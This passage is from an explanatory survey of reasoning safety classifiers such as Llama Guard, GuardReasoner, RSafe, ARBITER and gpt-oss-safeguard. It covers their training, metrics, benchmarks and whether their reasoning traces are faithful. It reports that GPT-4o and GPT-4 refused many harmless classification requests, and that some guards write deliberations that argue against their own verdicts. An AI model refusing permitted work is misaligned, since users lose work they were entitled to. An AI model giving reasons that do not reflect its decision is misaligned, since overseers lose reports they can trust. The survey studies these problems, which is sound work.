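# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Safety Classifiers of Harmful Content, and Its Limits

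## What a safety guard decides, and what it means to reason first

A safety guard is a model that classifies content, such as a prompt, a reply or an image, as harmful or unharmful. This label is the verdict. The guard is separate from the model that answers users. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) observe in *Safety Through Reasoning* that most production applications need another layer of protection, and that classifiers are the most widely used kind.

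Earlier guards mostly gave only a verdict. Since 2025, many guards first write out their reasoning about what the content asks for, which rule it might break, and whether an innocent reading fits better. A guard that does this is a reasoning guard, and the text it writes before the verdict is its reasoning trace. A guard that gives only a verdict is a direct guard. Researchers still disagree over whether the trace improves the verdict.

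### Where the guard sits and what it labels

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a guard usually works with a chatbot. The guard first reads the user's prompt. If the prompt breaks a rule, the system blocks it; otherwise the chatbot writes a reply. The guard then reads the prompt and reply together, and the system either blocks the reply or sends it to the user. One exchange can therefore require two calls to the guard.

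Guards also screen what people write for each other. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), for instance, describes using OpenAI's moderation model to score articles, Amazon reviews and posts on X in categories such as hate speech and violence. This use is older than screening chatbot conversations, and tools built for it work poorly on them. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) say this is because people on social media state their views, whereas people talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, and a request can be harmful even when it sounds friendly.

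What counts as harmful depends on the policy, the written rules that the guard applies. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines moderation as a function that returns 1 if the content x is harmful under a policy p, and 0 otherwise. The right verdict on the same x can therefore change when p changes. "I will kill you" counts as violence under the categories of OpenAI's moderation model, though Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that it may be unobjectionable in a work of fiction.

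For chatbots there are usually three questions. Is the prompt harmful? Is the reply harmful? Is the reply a refusal? Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, who built one of the early reasoning guards, write all three as a single function of the prompt X and the reply S:

(y_prompt, y_reply, y_refusal) = G(X, S)

The first two labels are "harmful" or "unharmful", and the third is "refusal" or "compliance".

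A prompt and its reply can get different labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that harmfully suggests stealing one from the zoo. A dangerous question can also get a safe answer. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged the question and answer as a whole, so a dangerous question paired with an answer that defuses it counts as safe.

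Refusal needs its own label because a reply can be harmless whether or not it helps. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. The chatbot may explain the command, or it may mistake the question for one about violence and refuse. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildGuard* that neither reply is harmful. But the second wrongly refuses a harmless request, and a harm label wouldn't show this mistake.

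### Llama Guard, a direct guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues built it by further training the smallest Llama 2 language model, which has seven billion parameters, to classify conversations. Llama Guard set the pattern for the direct guard, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) counts WildGuard, Aegis and ShieldGemma among the guards that adopted its template.

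The input to Llama Guard has four parts, in this order: a policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the output format. The policy is a numbered list of categories with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each. Meta's own list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The model's first token, the unit of text that a language model writes at a single step, is either "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", the model lists the violated categories on a second line. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a harm score, and an operator can set any threshold for it.

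Meta's in-house red team, which probes the company's models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and replies. The developers used three quarters of these for training. In some of the harmful examples, they deleted the violated categories from the policy in the input and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the policy it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm.

The results depended a good deal on whose policy the test followed. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a guard that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation model 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's model scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Both did much worse on ToxicChat, which was neither company's own test set. Llama Guard scored 0.626 there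 and OpenAI's model 0.588.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting comes from work on arithmetic and other puzzles, not from safety. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into a prompt, and large models then solved new problems step by step, as the examples did. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but on single-step problems it helped very little or lowered accuracy.

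In one of their control experiments, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning, so extra tokens alone didn't help. In another, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and the benefit again disappeared, since an answer can only draw on steps that precede it. Text that a guard writes after its verdict is therefore called an explanation rather than reasoning, because it may justify the verdict but cannot have produced it.

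Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the worked examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed the result back with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

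Developers have since trained models to reason without being prompted to. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) classes two of these, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, as large reasoning models. Two training methods matter for guards. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and receives a reward when they end in the right answer.

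### Two routes to a verdict

Write x for the content (along with the policy, where the guard receives one), y for the verdict and r for the reasoning trace. A direct guard computes

P(y | x)

which is the probability of each label given the content. A reasoning guard first samples a trace, token by token, and then computes the probability of each label given the content and that trace:

r ~ P(r | x), then P(y | x, r)

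After the model finishes its trace, Chegini and colleagues carry out the second stage by appending the opening of a "classification" field and reading the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. The resulting score depends on that trace, so a different trace for the same content could give a different score.

Zheng and colleagues write the second stage, which produces the verdict, as a function of the trace r alone. This is an idealisation for a language model. The content is still in the model's context when it writes the verdict, so the procedure does not force the model to base its verdict on the trace.

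A guard that looks nothing up generates its trace r only from the content x, its own parameters and random sampling. Anyone who already has x therefore learns nothing more about the true label from r. Na states this as I(Y; R | X) = 0, which means that, given the content, the mutual information between the label and the trace is zero.

A trace adds no information beyond x and the model's general knowledge, but it does add computation (a point Na also makes). Similarly, a large number determines its own factors, but finding them still takes work. A model does a limited amount of computation per token. A direct guard has to reach its verdict in a single pass, whereas a trace of T tokens gives the model T further passes, and the later ones can build on the text from earlier ones. For example, Zheng and colleagues use the prompt "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?", which contains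 nothing that sounds violent or obscene. A trace can include the facts that the shows are under copyright, that downloading them for free infringes it, and that the policy forbids copyright violations, which makes the verdict easy to reach. How much a trace helps must depend on how many steps lie between the content and the verdict, and for a blunt request for bomb-making instructions there may be hardly any.

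### How to score a guard

Suppose a guard gives a harm score to each of 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful. The operator can flag every prompt that scores above 0.5 or choose a stricter threshold. The counts below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any guard.

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 20 | 50 |
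| Harmless prompts flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts let through | 855 | 891 |
| Precision | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 71.1% | 62.9% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 80 out of 125 in the first column. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, here 45 out of 900.

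F1, the usual headline score for guards, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and stays close to the lower of the two. Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2023 moderation model on ToxicChat and measured a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of these is 48%, but F1 was 20.6%. Headline scores also depend on how a study averages over test sets. Liu and colleagues weight each set by its size, while Na computes a size-weighted average for each of the three questions and then averages the three results equally.

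Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when harmful prompts are rare. A guard that flagged nothing would score 90% on these prompts, and in the table accuracy rises even as the guard begins to miss half of the harmful ones.

The second column also illustrates recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator raises the threshold until the guard wrongly flags no more than, for example, 1% of harmless items, then measures the share of harmful items it still catches, which is 50% here. According to Chegini and colleagues, deployed classifiers often have to keep the false-positive rate below 1%, since every false alarm blocks a legitimate request. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled from real traffic. A million such prompts would contain 400 about self-harm, and a self-harm detector with a 1% false-positive rate would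 wrongly flag almost 10,000 of the rest. Even if it caught all 400, only about one flag in 26 would be correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But false-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a guard can have an excellent AUROC and still have poor recall at those rates, where its operator wants to run it.

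### The common test sets

Six test sets come up again and again in studies of guards.

- ToxicChat has 10,166 prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in the spring of 2023. About 7% are toxic.
- OpenAI Moderation, which Markov and colleagues released, has 1,680 texts from web pages and language models, with labels for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.
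- WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, has about 1,700 pairs of prompt and reply with human labels for all three questions. It mixes direct requests with jailbreaks, prompts that use some trick to get past a model's refusals.
- BeaverTails pairs provocative questions with a small model's answers and labels each pair across 14 categories of harm. Guard studies commonly test on about 3,000 pairs.
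- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), lists 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation. Its original purpose was to compare attacks on chatbots.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe counterparts. Guard studies mostly classify chatbots' replies to these prompts.

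Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Rao and colleagues measured agreement among WildGuardTest's annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. The crowdworkers who labeled the larger edition of BeaverTails agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time. A one-point lead in F1 on such sets is weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

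### Two promises

Builders of reasoning guards promise better verdicts and reasons that a person can check. Liu and colleagues criticize direct guards for performing poorly and for giving a label without explaining it. Zheng and colleagues say that a reasoning guard lets an operator trace each blocked item back to the rule it broke.

Either promise could hold without the other. A trace might raise F1 and still misstate what determined the verdict. It might also change no verdicts but give a moderator something useful to read, which Na, who doubts the first promise, accepts as a possible reason to generate it. But the moderator can use the trace to check the guard's reasons only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the verdict, and counting correct labels cannot establish that.

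## How a guard is trained to reason before its verdict

### Prompting a general model

The simplest reasoning guard needs no training. An operator gives a general-purpose language model the policy and the content, and asks it to reason before classifying. Zheng and colleagues, for example, wrote a prompt that lists 18 categories of harm, from violence to espionage, followed by the conversation. The prompt ends by telling the model to think step by step between two tags and then put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box, where a program can find it.

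Here is an invented example of what such a guard might read and write:

- Prompt: "My ex changed the password on the email account we used to share. Which security questions do providers usually ask, so I can get back in?"
- Reasoning trace: "The user wants to get into an email account. They used to have access, but the other owner has taken it away. Guessing the security questions would get round that. The policy forbids helping anyone into an account without permission."
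- Verdict: harmful

Reasoning helps some models more than others. Liu and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models with and without reasoning and averaged their F1 scores over prompts, replies and refusals. GPT-4o's average rose from 73.7% to 78.6%, but GPT-4's rose only from 79.6% to 79.9%. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also saw GPT-4o improve with reasoning, from 64.4% to 71.2% on average over four test sets.

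These figures are hard to interpret because chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse to classify them too. GPT-4o refused 37% of Liu and colleagues' requests and GPT-4 refused 25%, and the team counted these as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal". They don't report whether the reasoning prompt changed the refusal rate, so GPT-4o's gain may come partly from fewer refusals.

Results for the same model also differ widely between papers. GPT-4o without reasoning has an F1 on ToxicChat of 64.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 39.8% in Wen and colleagues' and 22.6% in Zheng and colleagues'. The teams prompted it differently, so a guard may outscore GPT-4o only because GPT-4o was prompted poorly.

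Prompting can work badly with the small models that an operator can afford to run on every message. When Zheng and colleagues gave their reasoning prompt to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, its F1 score on XSTest replies was 37.4%. Training raised the score to 81.6%.

### ThinkGuard: critiques from a stronger model

Wen and colleagues used distillation to build ThinkGuard. They took 15,000 labelled pairs of prompt and reply from BeaverTails. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then wrote critiques, short texts on why each pair was safe or unsafe. Finally, the team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a later and slightly larger version of Meta's guard, on the labels and critiques together. With x for the prompt and reply, y for the correct label and c for the critique, the loss for one example is

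L = −log P(y | x) − log P(c | x, y)

The first term penalises a wrong verdict. The second penalises the model for finding the teacher's critique unlikely, given the content and the verdict.

ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its critique, so the critique is an explanation and ThinkGuard is, despite its name, a direct guard. An operator who needs only the verdict can stop the model there. Training on critiques can still affect verdicts, because it changes the same weights that produce the label. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) also uses written reasoning to train a guard that does not write it out in use.

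Wen and colleagues also trained a version that wrote the critique before the verdict. With 15,000 examples, it reached 78.1% accuracy on BeaverTails, compared with 81.2% for ThinkGuard. They conclude that verdict-first training is consistently better, but with 9,000 examples the critique-first version had a higher F1 (71.0% versus 69.9%) despite its lower accuracy.

In their headline result, ThinkGuard's accuracy on BeaverTails is 16 points above Llama Guard 3's 65.2%. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on labels. Llama Guard 3 reached 79.1% when the team fine-tuned it on labels alone, so the critiques account for about two of the 16 points. Averaged over four test sets, the critiques raised F1 from 72.3% to 74.8%. All of that increase came from ToxicChat and WildGuard's data, and the label-only version had slightly higher F1 on BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation.

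### GuardReasoner: imitation, then preference

GuardReasoner, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2025, does write its reasoning first. Its training has two stages.

The first is reasoning supervised fine-tuning, or R-SFT. The team pooled the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. For each example, GPT-4o received the prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and wrote the steps that lead from one to the other. The instructions asked for small steps and for a conclusion consistent with them. This produced 127,544 traces with an average of 3.6 steps. Three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, then learned to reproduce them by minimising

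L_R-SFT = −E[log P_θ(R, Y | I, X, S)]

Here I is the instruction, X the prompt, S the reply, R the trace and Y the labels. θ is the model's parameters, and E is an average over the training data. The model learns to write the trace and the labels as a single text. For the largest model, that text averages about 260 tokens, compared with 17 for a guard that writes only labels, so most of the loss comes from predicting the trace.

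The second stage concentrates on examples near the border between harmful and harmless. The fine-tuned guard writes k outputs for each training example, with enough randomness that they can disagree. An example counts as a hard sample if some of the verdicts are right and some are wrong; otherwise it is dropped. To find more hard samples, Liu and colleagues trained three more guards on different subsets of the data and added the ones those guards found. They ended up with 14,000 to 23,000 pairs of outputs, depending on the model's size.

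For each hard sample they pick one output with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then trains the guard to favour the right one. Their weighted version, hard-sample DPO (HS-DPO), minimises

L_HS-DPO = −E[α log σ(A − B)]

A = β log [P_θ(R⁺, Y⁺ | I, X, S) / P_ref(R⁺, Y⁺ | I, X, S)]

B = β log [P_θ(R⁻, Y⁻ | I, X, S) / P_ref(R⁻, Y⁻ | I, X, S)]

The plus sign marks the output with the right verdict, and the minus sign marks the one with the wrong verdict. P_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the guard from before this stage. A therefore measures how much more likely the plus output has become during this stage, and B does the same for the minus output. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as A − B increases. The constant β, here 0.01, controls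 how strongly the loss keeps the guard close to the reference model.

The weight α makes harder samples count for more:

α = 1 + Norm(k_incorr − k_corr, γ)

The two counts are the numbers of wrong and right outputs, and Norm scales their difference to between −γ and γ. Since γ is 0.2, weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest sample can count at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

HS-DPO gives extra weight to examples the guard usually gets wrong, but some of these may be mislabeled rather than hard. Sreedhar and colleagues were more cautious. They had a reasoning guard classify each training example four times and counted an example as difficult only if the guard got it right two or three times. The guard got about 85% of examples right all four times. Fine-tuning it again with extra copies of the difficult examples raised F1 by about 0.5%.

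Training on hard samples with HS-DPO raised the largest GuardReasoner model's average F1 only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Nearly all of its performance came from the earlier R-SFT stage, which trained it to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning traces.

Liu and colleagues' best-known comparison is with Llama Guard 3, which has the same eight-billion-parameter base and which GuardReasoner beats by 20.8 points. The two models differ in training data as well as in reasoning, and GuardReasoner learned from the training portions of several of the test sets. The gap is largest in refusal detection (90.0% to 56.3%), which Llama Guard 3 has no label for because it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It is 12.6 points on prompts and 16.3 on replies. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires training the same model on the same data without reasoning traces, which Liu and colleagues also did.

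### RSafe: a reward for the right verdict

Zheng and colleagues wanted a guard that could apply policies absent from its training, and they argue that imitating labelled examples teaches a guard only the categories in those examples. They therefore trained RSafe without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning on about 10,000 public examples. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the reasoning prompt described above.

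For each example, the guard writes several traces and verdicts, and a simple program scores them. Let f be 1 if an output has the required format, with reasoning first and then a verdict, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the format is right and the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. With a weight w between them, the reward is

ρ = w·f + (1 − w)·a

The training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each output with the others for the same example. The advantage of output i among M outputs is its reward minus the group's average:

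A_i = ρ_i − (1/M) Σ_j ρ_j

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the guard from drifting too far from a frozen reference copy. RSafe writes four outputs per example. Suppose all four have the right format, three have the right verdict, and w is 0.1 (an invented value). The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and their average is 0.775. Subtracting the average gives each correct output an advantage of 0.225 and the wrong one −0.675. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the guard would learn nothing from the example. GRPO therefore concentrates on examples that the guard gets right only some of the time. HS-DPO does too, but it needs a separate search to find them.

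No part of the reward depends on the content of the trace, so a trace based on a misreading of the prompt gets the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right verdict.

RSafe has a higher F1 than GuardReasoner on four of six test sets, with less than a tenth of the training data. Its F1 is lower on the replies in BeaverTails and XSTest. The two guards have different base models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to reinforcement learning. Sreedhar and colleagues also used GRPO, training a guard on difficult samples after it had already learned from a strong teacher's traces, but the guard's overall score fell.

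Zheng and colleagues make their largest claim about harms and attacks absent from RSafe's training data. They kept WildGuardTest out of training and compared F1 scores on its prompts.

| | All prompts | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (8B) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 60.9% |
| RSafe | 77.2% | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| RSafe with the test set's own categories | 82.3% | 89.9% | 71.7% |

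RSafe does better against jailbreaks but worse on direct requests, and the two guards tie overall. It leads clearly only in the last row, where the prompt contains WildGuardTest's own categories. This is useful to an operator who can write down exactly what to block. But Llama Guard also accepts a policy in its input, and Zheng and colleagues report no run in which it received the same list.

It is also doubtful how new the harms were. RSafe gives two examples from outside its own categories: a question about Superman's home address, which WildGuardTest files under private information, and a request for misleading quotes about climate change. But the list in its published prompt includes "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Misinformation & Manipulation", so these two cases are at most new descriptions of harms already on the list.

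### ARBITER: a case for each side

The trace in the email example goes straight to the harmful reading. The user might instead be a co-owner who wants old messages back, and a guard that settles on one reading early may never consider the other. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, designed a guard called ARBITER to avoid this. It classifies prompts only, and its output has five parts:

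1. A safe hypothesis, the best case that the prompt is harmless, in at most 24 tokens.
2. An unsafe hypothesis, the best case that it is harmful, also in at most 24 tokens.
3. A deliberation of at most 40 tokens that compares the two and picks one.
4. A "winner", which is either "safe" or "unsafe".
5. The verdict, followed for harmful prompts by a list of the exact words in the prompt that make it harmful.

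The training traces come from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model that later becomes the guard. The model writes each of the two hypotheses from the prompt alone, without the other as input, and then writes the deliberation. The correct label determines the winning hypothesis and the verdict, and the harmful phrases come from human-readable annotations in an earlier dataset.

Islam and colleagues also changed the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over every token, so a one-word verdict has little weight beside the hundred or so tokens around it. Their alternative, multi-component supervised fine-tuning (MC-SFT), averages the loss within each part of the output and then adds up the parts:

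L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + 1.0 L_verdict + 1.0 L_phrases + 0.1 L_syntax + 0.2 L_alignment

The syntax term covers brackets and field names. The alignment term works on the model's internal representations, and its main part pulls the deliberation towards the hypothesis that matches the correct label.

Islam and colleagues trained a separate ARBITER model on each of three datasets. On WildGuard's test prompts, ARBITER scores an F1 of 89.1%, compared with 89.0% for GuardReasoner. On ToxicChat, it scores 82.3%, compared with 82.2% for an older direct classifier. Both leads are within the variation between ARBITER's training runs. The evidence for ARBITER is stronger on data unlike its training set, where it beats the other models trained on the same dataset in five of six comparisons.

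It is unclear how much of this comes from reasoning, because the new loss has such a large effect. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding a one-sided or two-sided trace lowered F1 on prompts in 17 of 18 comparisons with a guard that wrote no reasoning. With MC-SFT, the reasoning guards usually came out ahead, but Islam and colleagues did not train a guard with MC-SFT and no reasoning, so the new loss might have helped that guard too. Their experiments do isolate the effect of arguing both sides, because they used MC-SFT with both kinds of trace. The two-sided trace beat the one-sided trace in seven of nine comparisons, and its average lead across all nine was about one point.

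### Testing the phrases that ARBITER cites

ARBITER lists harmful phrases so that a moderator can quickly see what its verdict is based on. To test whether the verdict depends on those phrases, Islam and colleagues took harmful prompts that the guard had flagged correctly, deleted the listed phrases and ran the guard again. The average drop in the probability of "unsafe" across these prompts measures how much the verdict depended on the deleted phrases. Researchers call this measure comprehensiveness.

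The probability started at about 0.99 and fell with each phrase the team deleted. Once they had deleted every cited phrase, it was between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. Islam and colleagues conclude that the phrases are faithful.

The test supports a narrower claim, because removing a prompt's harmful words usually makes it less harmful, and any competent guard should then lower its score, even one that cites nothing. Deleting "security questions" and "get back in" from the email example, for instance, leaves hardly anything to object to. Deleting other phrases of the same length would be a useful control, but Islam and colleagues don't report one. Where the probability stays at 0.56, the guard must also be relying on words it did not cite. The test also covers only the cited phrases, which come after the verdict, and not the two hypotheses or the deliberation.

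### When the teacher already knows the answer

In several of these recipes the teacher saw the correct label before it wrote a word of reasoning.

| Guard | Who writes the training traces | Does the writer see the label? | How else the label enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | GPT-4o and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | Yes | As the verdict to imitate |
| GuardReasoner, first stage | GPT-4o | Yes | As the verdict to imitate |
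| GuardReasoner, second stage | The guard | No | In the choice of preferred output |
| Sreedhar and colleagues' guards | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | As the verdict to imitate |
| RSafe | The guard | No | In the reward |
| ARBITER | Its own base model | No | In the winner, the verdict and the alignment term |

A teacher that isn't shown the correct label will sometimes answer wrongly, and the student will then learn from a mistaken argument. For this reason, *Beyond Answers* (2024), which is about distilling reasoning into small models generally, puts the correct answer in the teacher's input. In *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023), the teacher answers without seeing the label, and where it is wrong, the student learns from the label alone. The student therefore gets no reasoning traces for the examples that the teacher found hardest.

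A teacher that is given the label, however, only has to justify it, not work out whether the content is harmful. In one of Wen and colleagues' published examples, a user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the label is unsafe, with violence among the categories. The DeepSeek-based teacher starts with why the conversation counts as unsafe. It soon identifies theft, which is sensible, but then has to account for violence, which no one would have inferred from the question alone: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations."

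*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measures how an answer in the teacher's input affects its reasoning on tasks unrelated to safety. When the experimenters replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, the teacher reasoned its way to the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, four to five times as often as a teacher given no answer. A safety teacher that behaves the same way would produce arguments for wrong labels as readily as for correct ones, and the human labels in these datasets contain many errors.

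The student inherits this way of writing, but it has no label to start from when it is in use. If P_T(r | x, y) is the probability that the teacher writes trace r for content x with label y, the traces in the training data follow

P(r | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P_T(r | x, y)

A writer who first picked a verdict, with probability P(y | x), and then argued for it would produce texts with this same distribution. So would a student that imitated the data perfectly. The student's internal computation might still differ from the writer's, and the trace might still help it reach the verdict, but the training does not particularly encourage it to weigh the evidence before choosing a verdict.

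Developers have mostly treated the problem as one of wording. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's traces and found that many repeated themselves, ran too long or openly mentioned the correct label. They used text-matching rules and a second language model to filter out such traces, then regenerated them. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), a method for training text classifiers in general, likewise gives the teacher the label and forbids it to repeat the label in the trace. These measures can exclude traces that mention the label, but not traces that argue from it without mentioning it.

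A one-sided argument can also persuade the people checking it. Liu and colleagues collected the test examples on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the label and asked three annotators to relabel them while viewing the guard's verdict and reasoning trace. With the new labels, GuardReasoner's average F1 rose from 84.1% to 91.0%. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but the annotators reviewed only the guard's apparent errors, so any change could only raise its score. Liu and colleagues concede that such agreement is a crude measure of explainability.

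A model that writes its reasoning without seeing the label has no given answer to justify, but its reasoning can still be poor. RSafe's traces are the guard's own attempts to reach a verdict, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their quality is limited by the base model's ability to reason. The reward also does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

The base model wrote the deliberations in ARBITER's training data without help, so they sometimes favour the wrong side but are still followed by the correct label. Islam and colleagues describe no step that removes these examples, and the alignment term only discourages the mismatch. The guard can therefore learn to argue for one verdict and output another. Two annotators read 200 of its traces and found that the deliberation agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of them. In the other 15% or so, a moderator reading the deliberation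 would find no argument for ARBITER's decision to flag or pass the prompt.

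## Reasoning from a written policy, and where it breaks

GuardReasoner and ARBITER learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so an operator who wants to change that definition has to relabel the examples and train the guard again. Other guards read the operator's policy along with the content each time they run, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. Llama Guard already read a policy this way, but its training data followed a single list of categories. Developers want newer guards to apply rules that were not in the training data, such as a gaming forum's rule about posts that discuss cheating.

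### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning guard that applies whatever policy the operator supplies. Its two versions have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify them. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts it with the company's older classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. Those classifiers are not given the policy the labellers followed, so they have to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common.

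The operator puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds a model's standing instructions, and the content to be classified in the user message. The content can be a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation. The model first writes a reasoning trace in one channel, where it works through the rules that might apply and any edge cases. It then writes its verdict in another channel, in the format the policy specifies. A program can act on the verdict alone and store the trace in case a moderator wants to check it.

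The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

An operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high in the system message, for example by writing "Reasoning: high". The default is medium. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, a developer of open-source online safety tools, recommends low effort for straightforward content and higher effort where several rules interact. Higher effort makes the trace much longer. In tests reported in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), the smaller model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at high effort and 146 at low effort.

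### How to write the policy

The guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and four to six short examples covering both. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which can confuse the model. The policy should also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send unclear cases to a person.

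In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model can still give reasonable output with about 10,000. A policy that is too short leaves out details the model needs, and one that is too long may confuse it. An operator can supply several policies at once, but OpenAI found that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy.

A sample policy on spam shows how fine the distinctions can be. Each message gets two labels, one for whether it is spam and one for whether it is a request for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but not spam itself. Under the policy, the model should choose one level lower when the severity is unclear.

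The output can be a single digit, a verdict with the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a sentence or two of rationale. The guide claims the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, but offers no measurements. The rationale comes after the verdict, but asking for one could still improve the verdict, because the model reads that instruction before it starts reasoning.

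### A policy with an exception

Suppose a local forum has this (invented) policy:

1. Posts may not give anyone's home address.
2. Rule 1 does not apply if the person has published the address as a business address.
3. Rule 2 does not apply if the post encourages readers to go there and confront the person.

A member writes: "Dana Reyes kept my deposit for a wedding cake. Her website says the bakery is at 14 Elm Row, which is also her house. She's in from eight, so if she owes you money too, go and bang on the door."

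Let a mean that the post gives a home address, b that the person has published it as a business address, and c that the post encourages a confrontation. Then

violation = a AND (NOT b OR c)

All three are true here, so the post breaks the policy. If the last sentence were "Order at least a week ahead", c would be false and the policy would allow the post, even though it would still name Dana, accuse her of keeping a deposit and reveal where she lives.

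A direct guard has to combine all three facts in a single pass, but a reasoning guard can take them one at a time: "The post gives Dana's home address, so rule 1 applies. Her website lists it as her bakery, so rule 2 would allow it. But the post tells readers to bang on her door, so rule 3 cancels the exception and the post breaks rule 1." The answer is then in the guard's context, and the guard only has to copy it as its verdict.

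### Accuracy, and OpenAI's caveat

OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives F1 scores on two public test sets and results from an internal test. In the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them.

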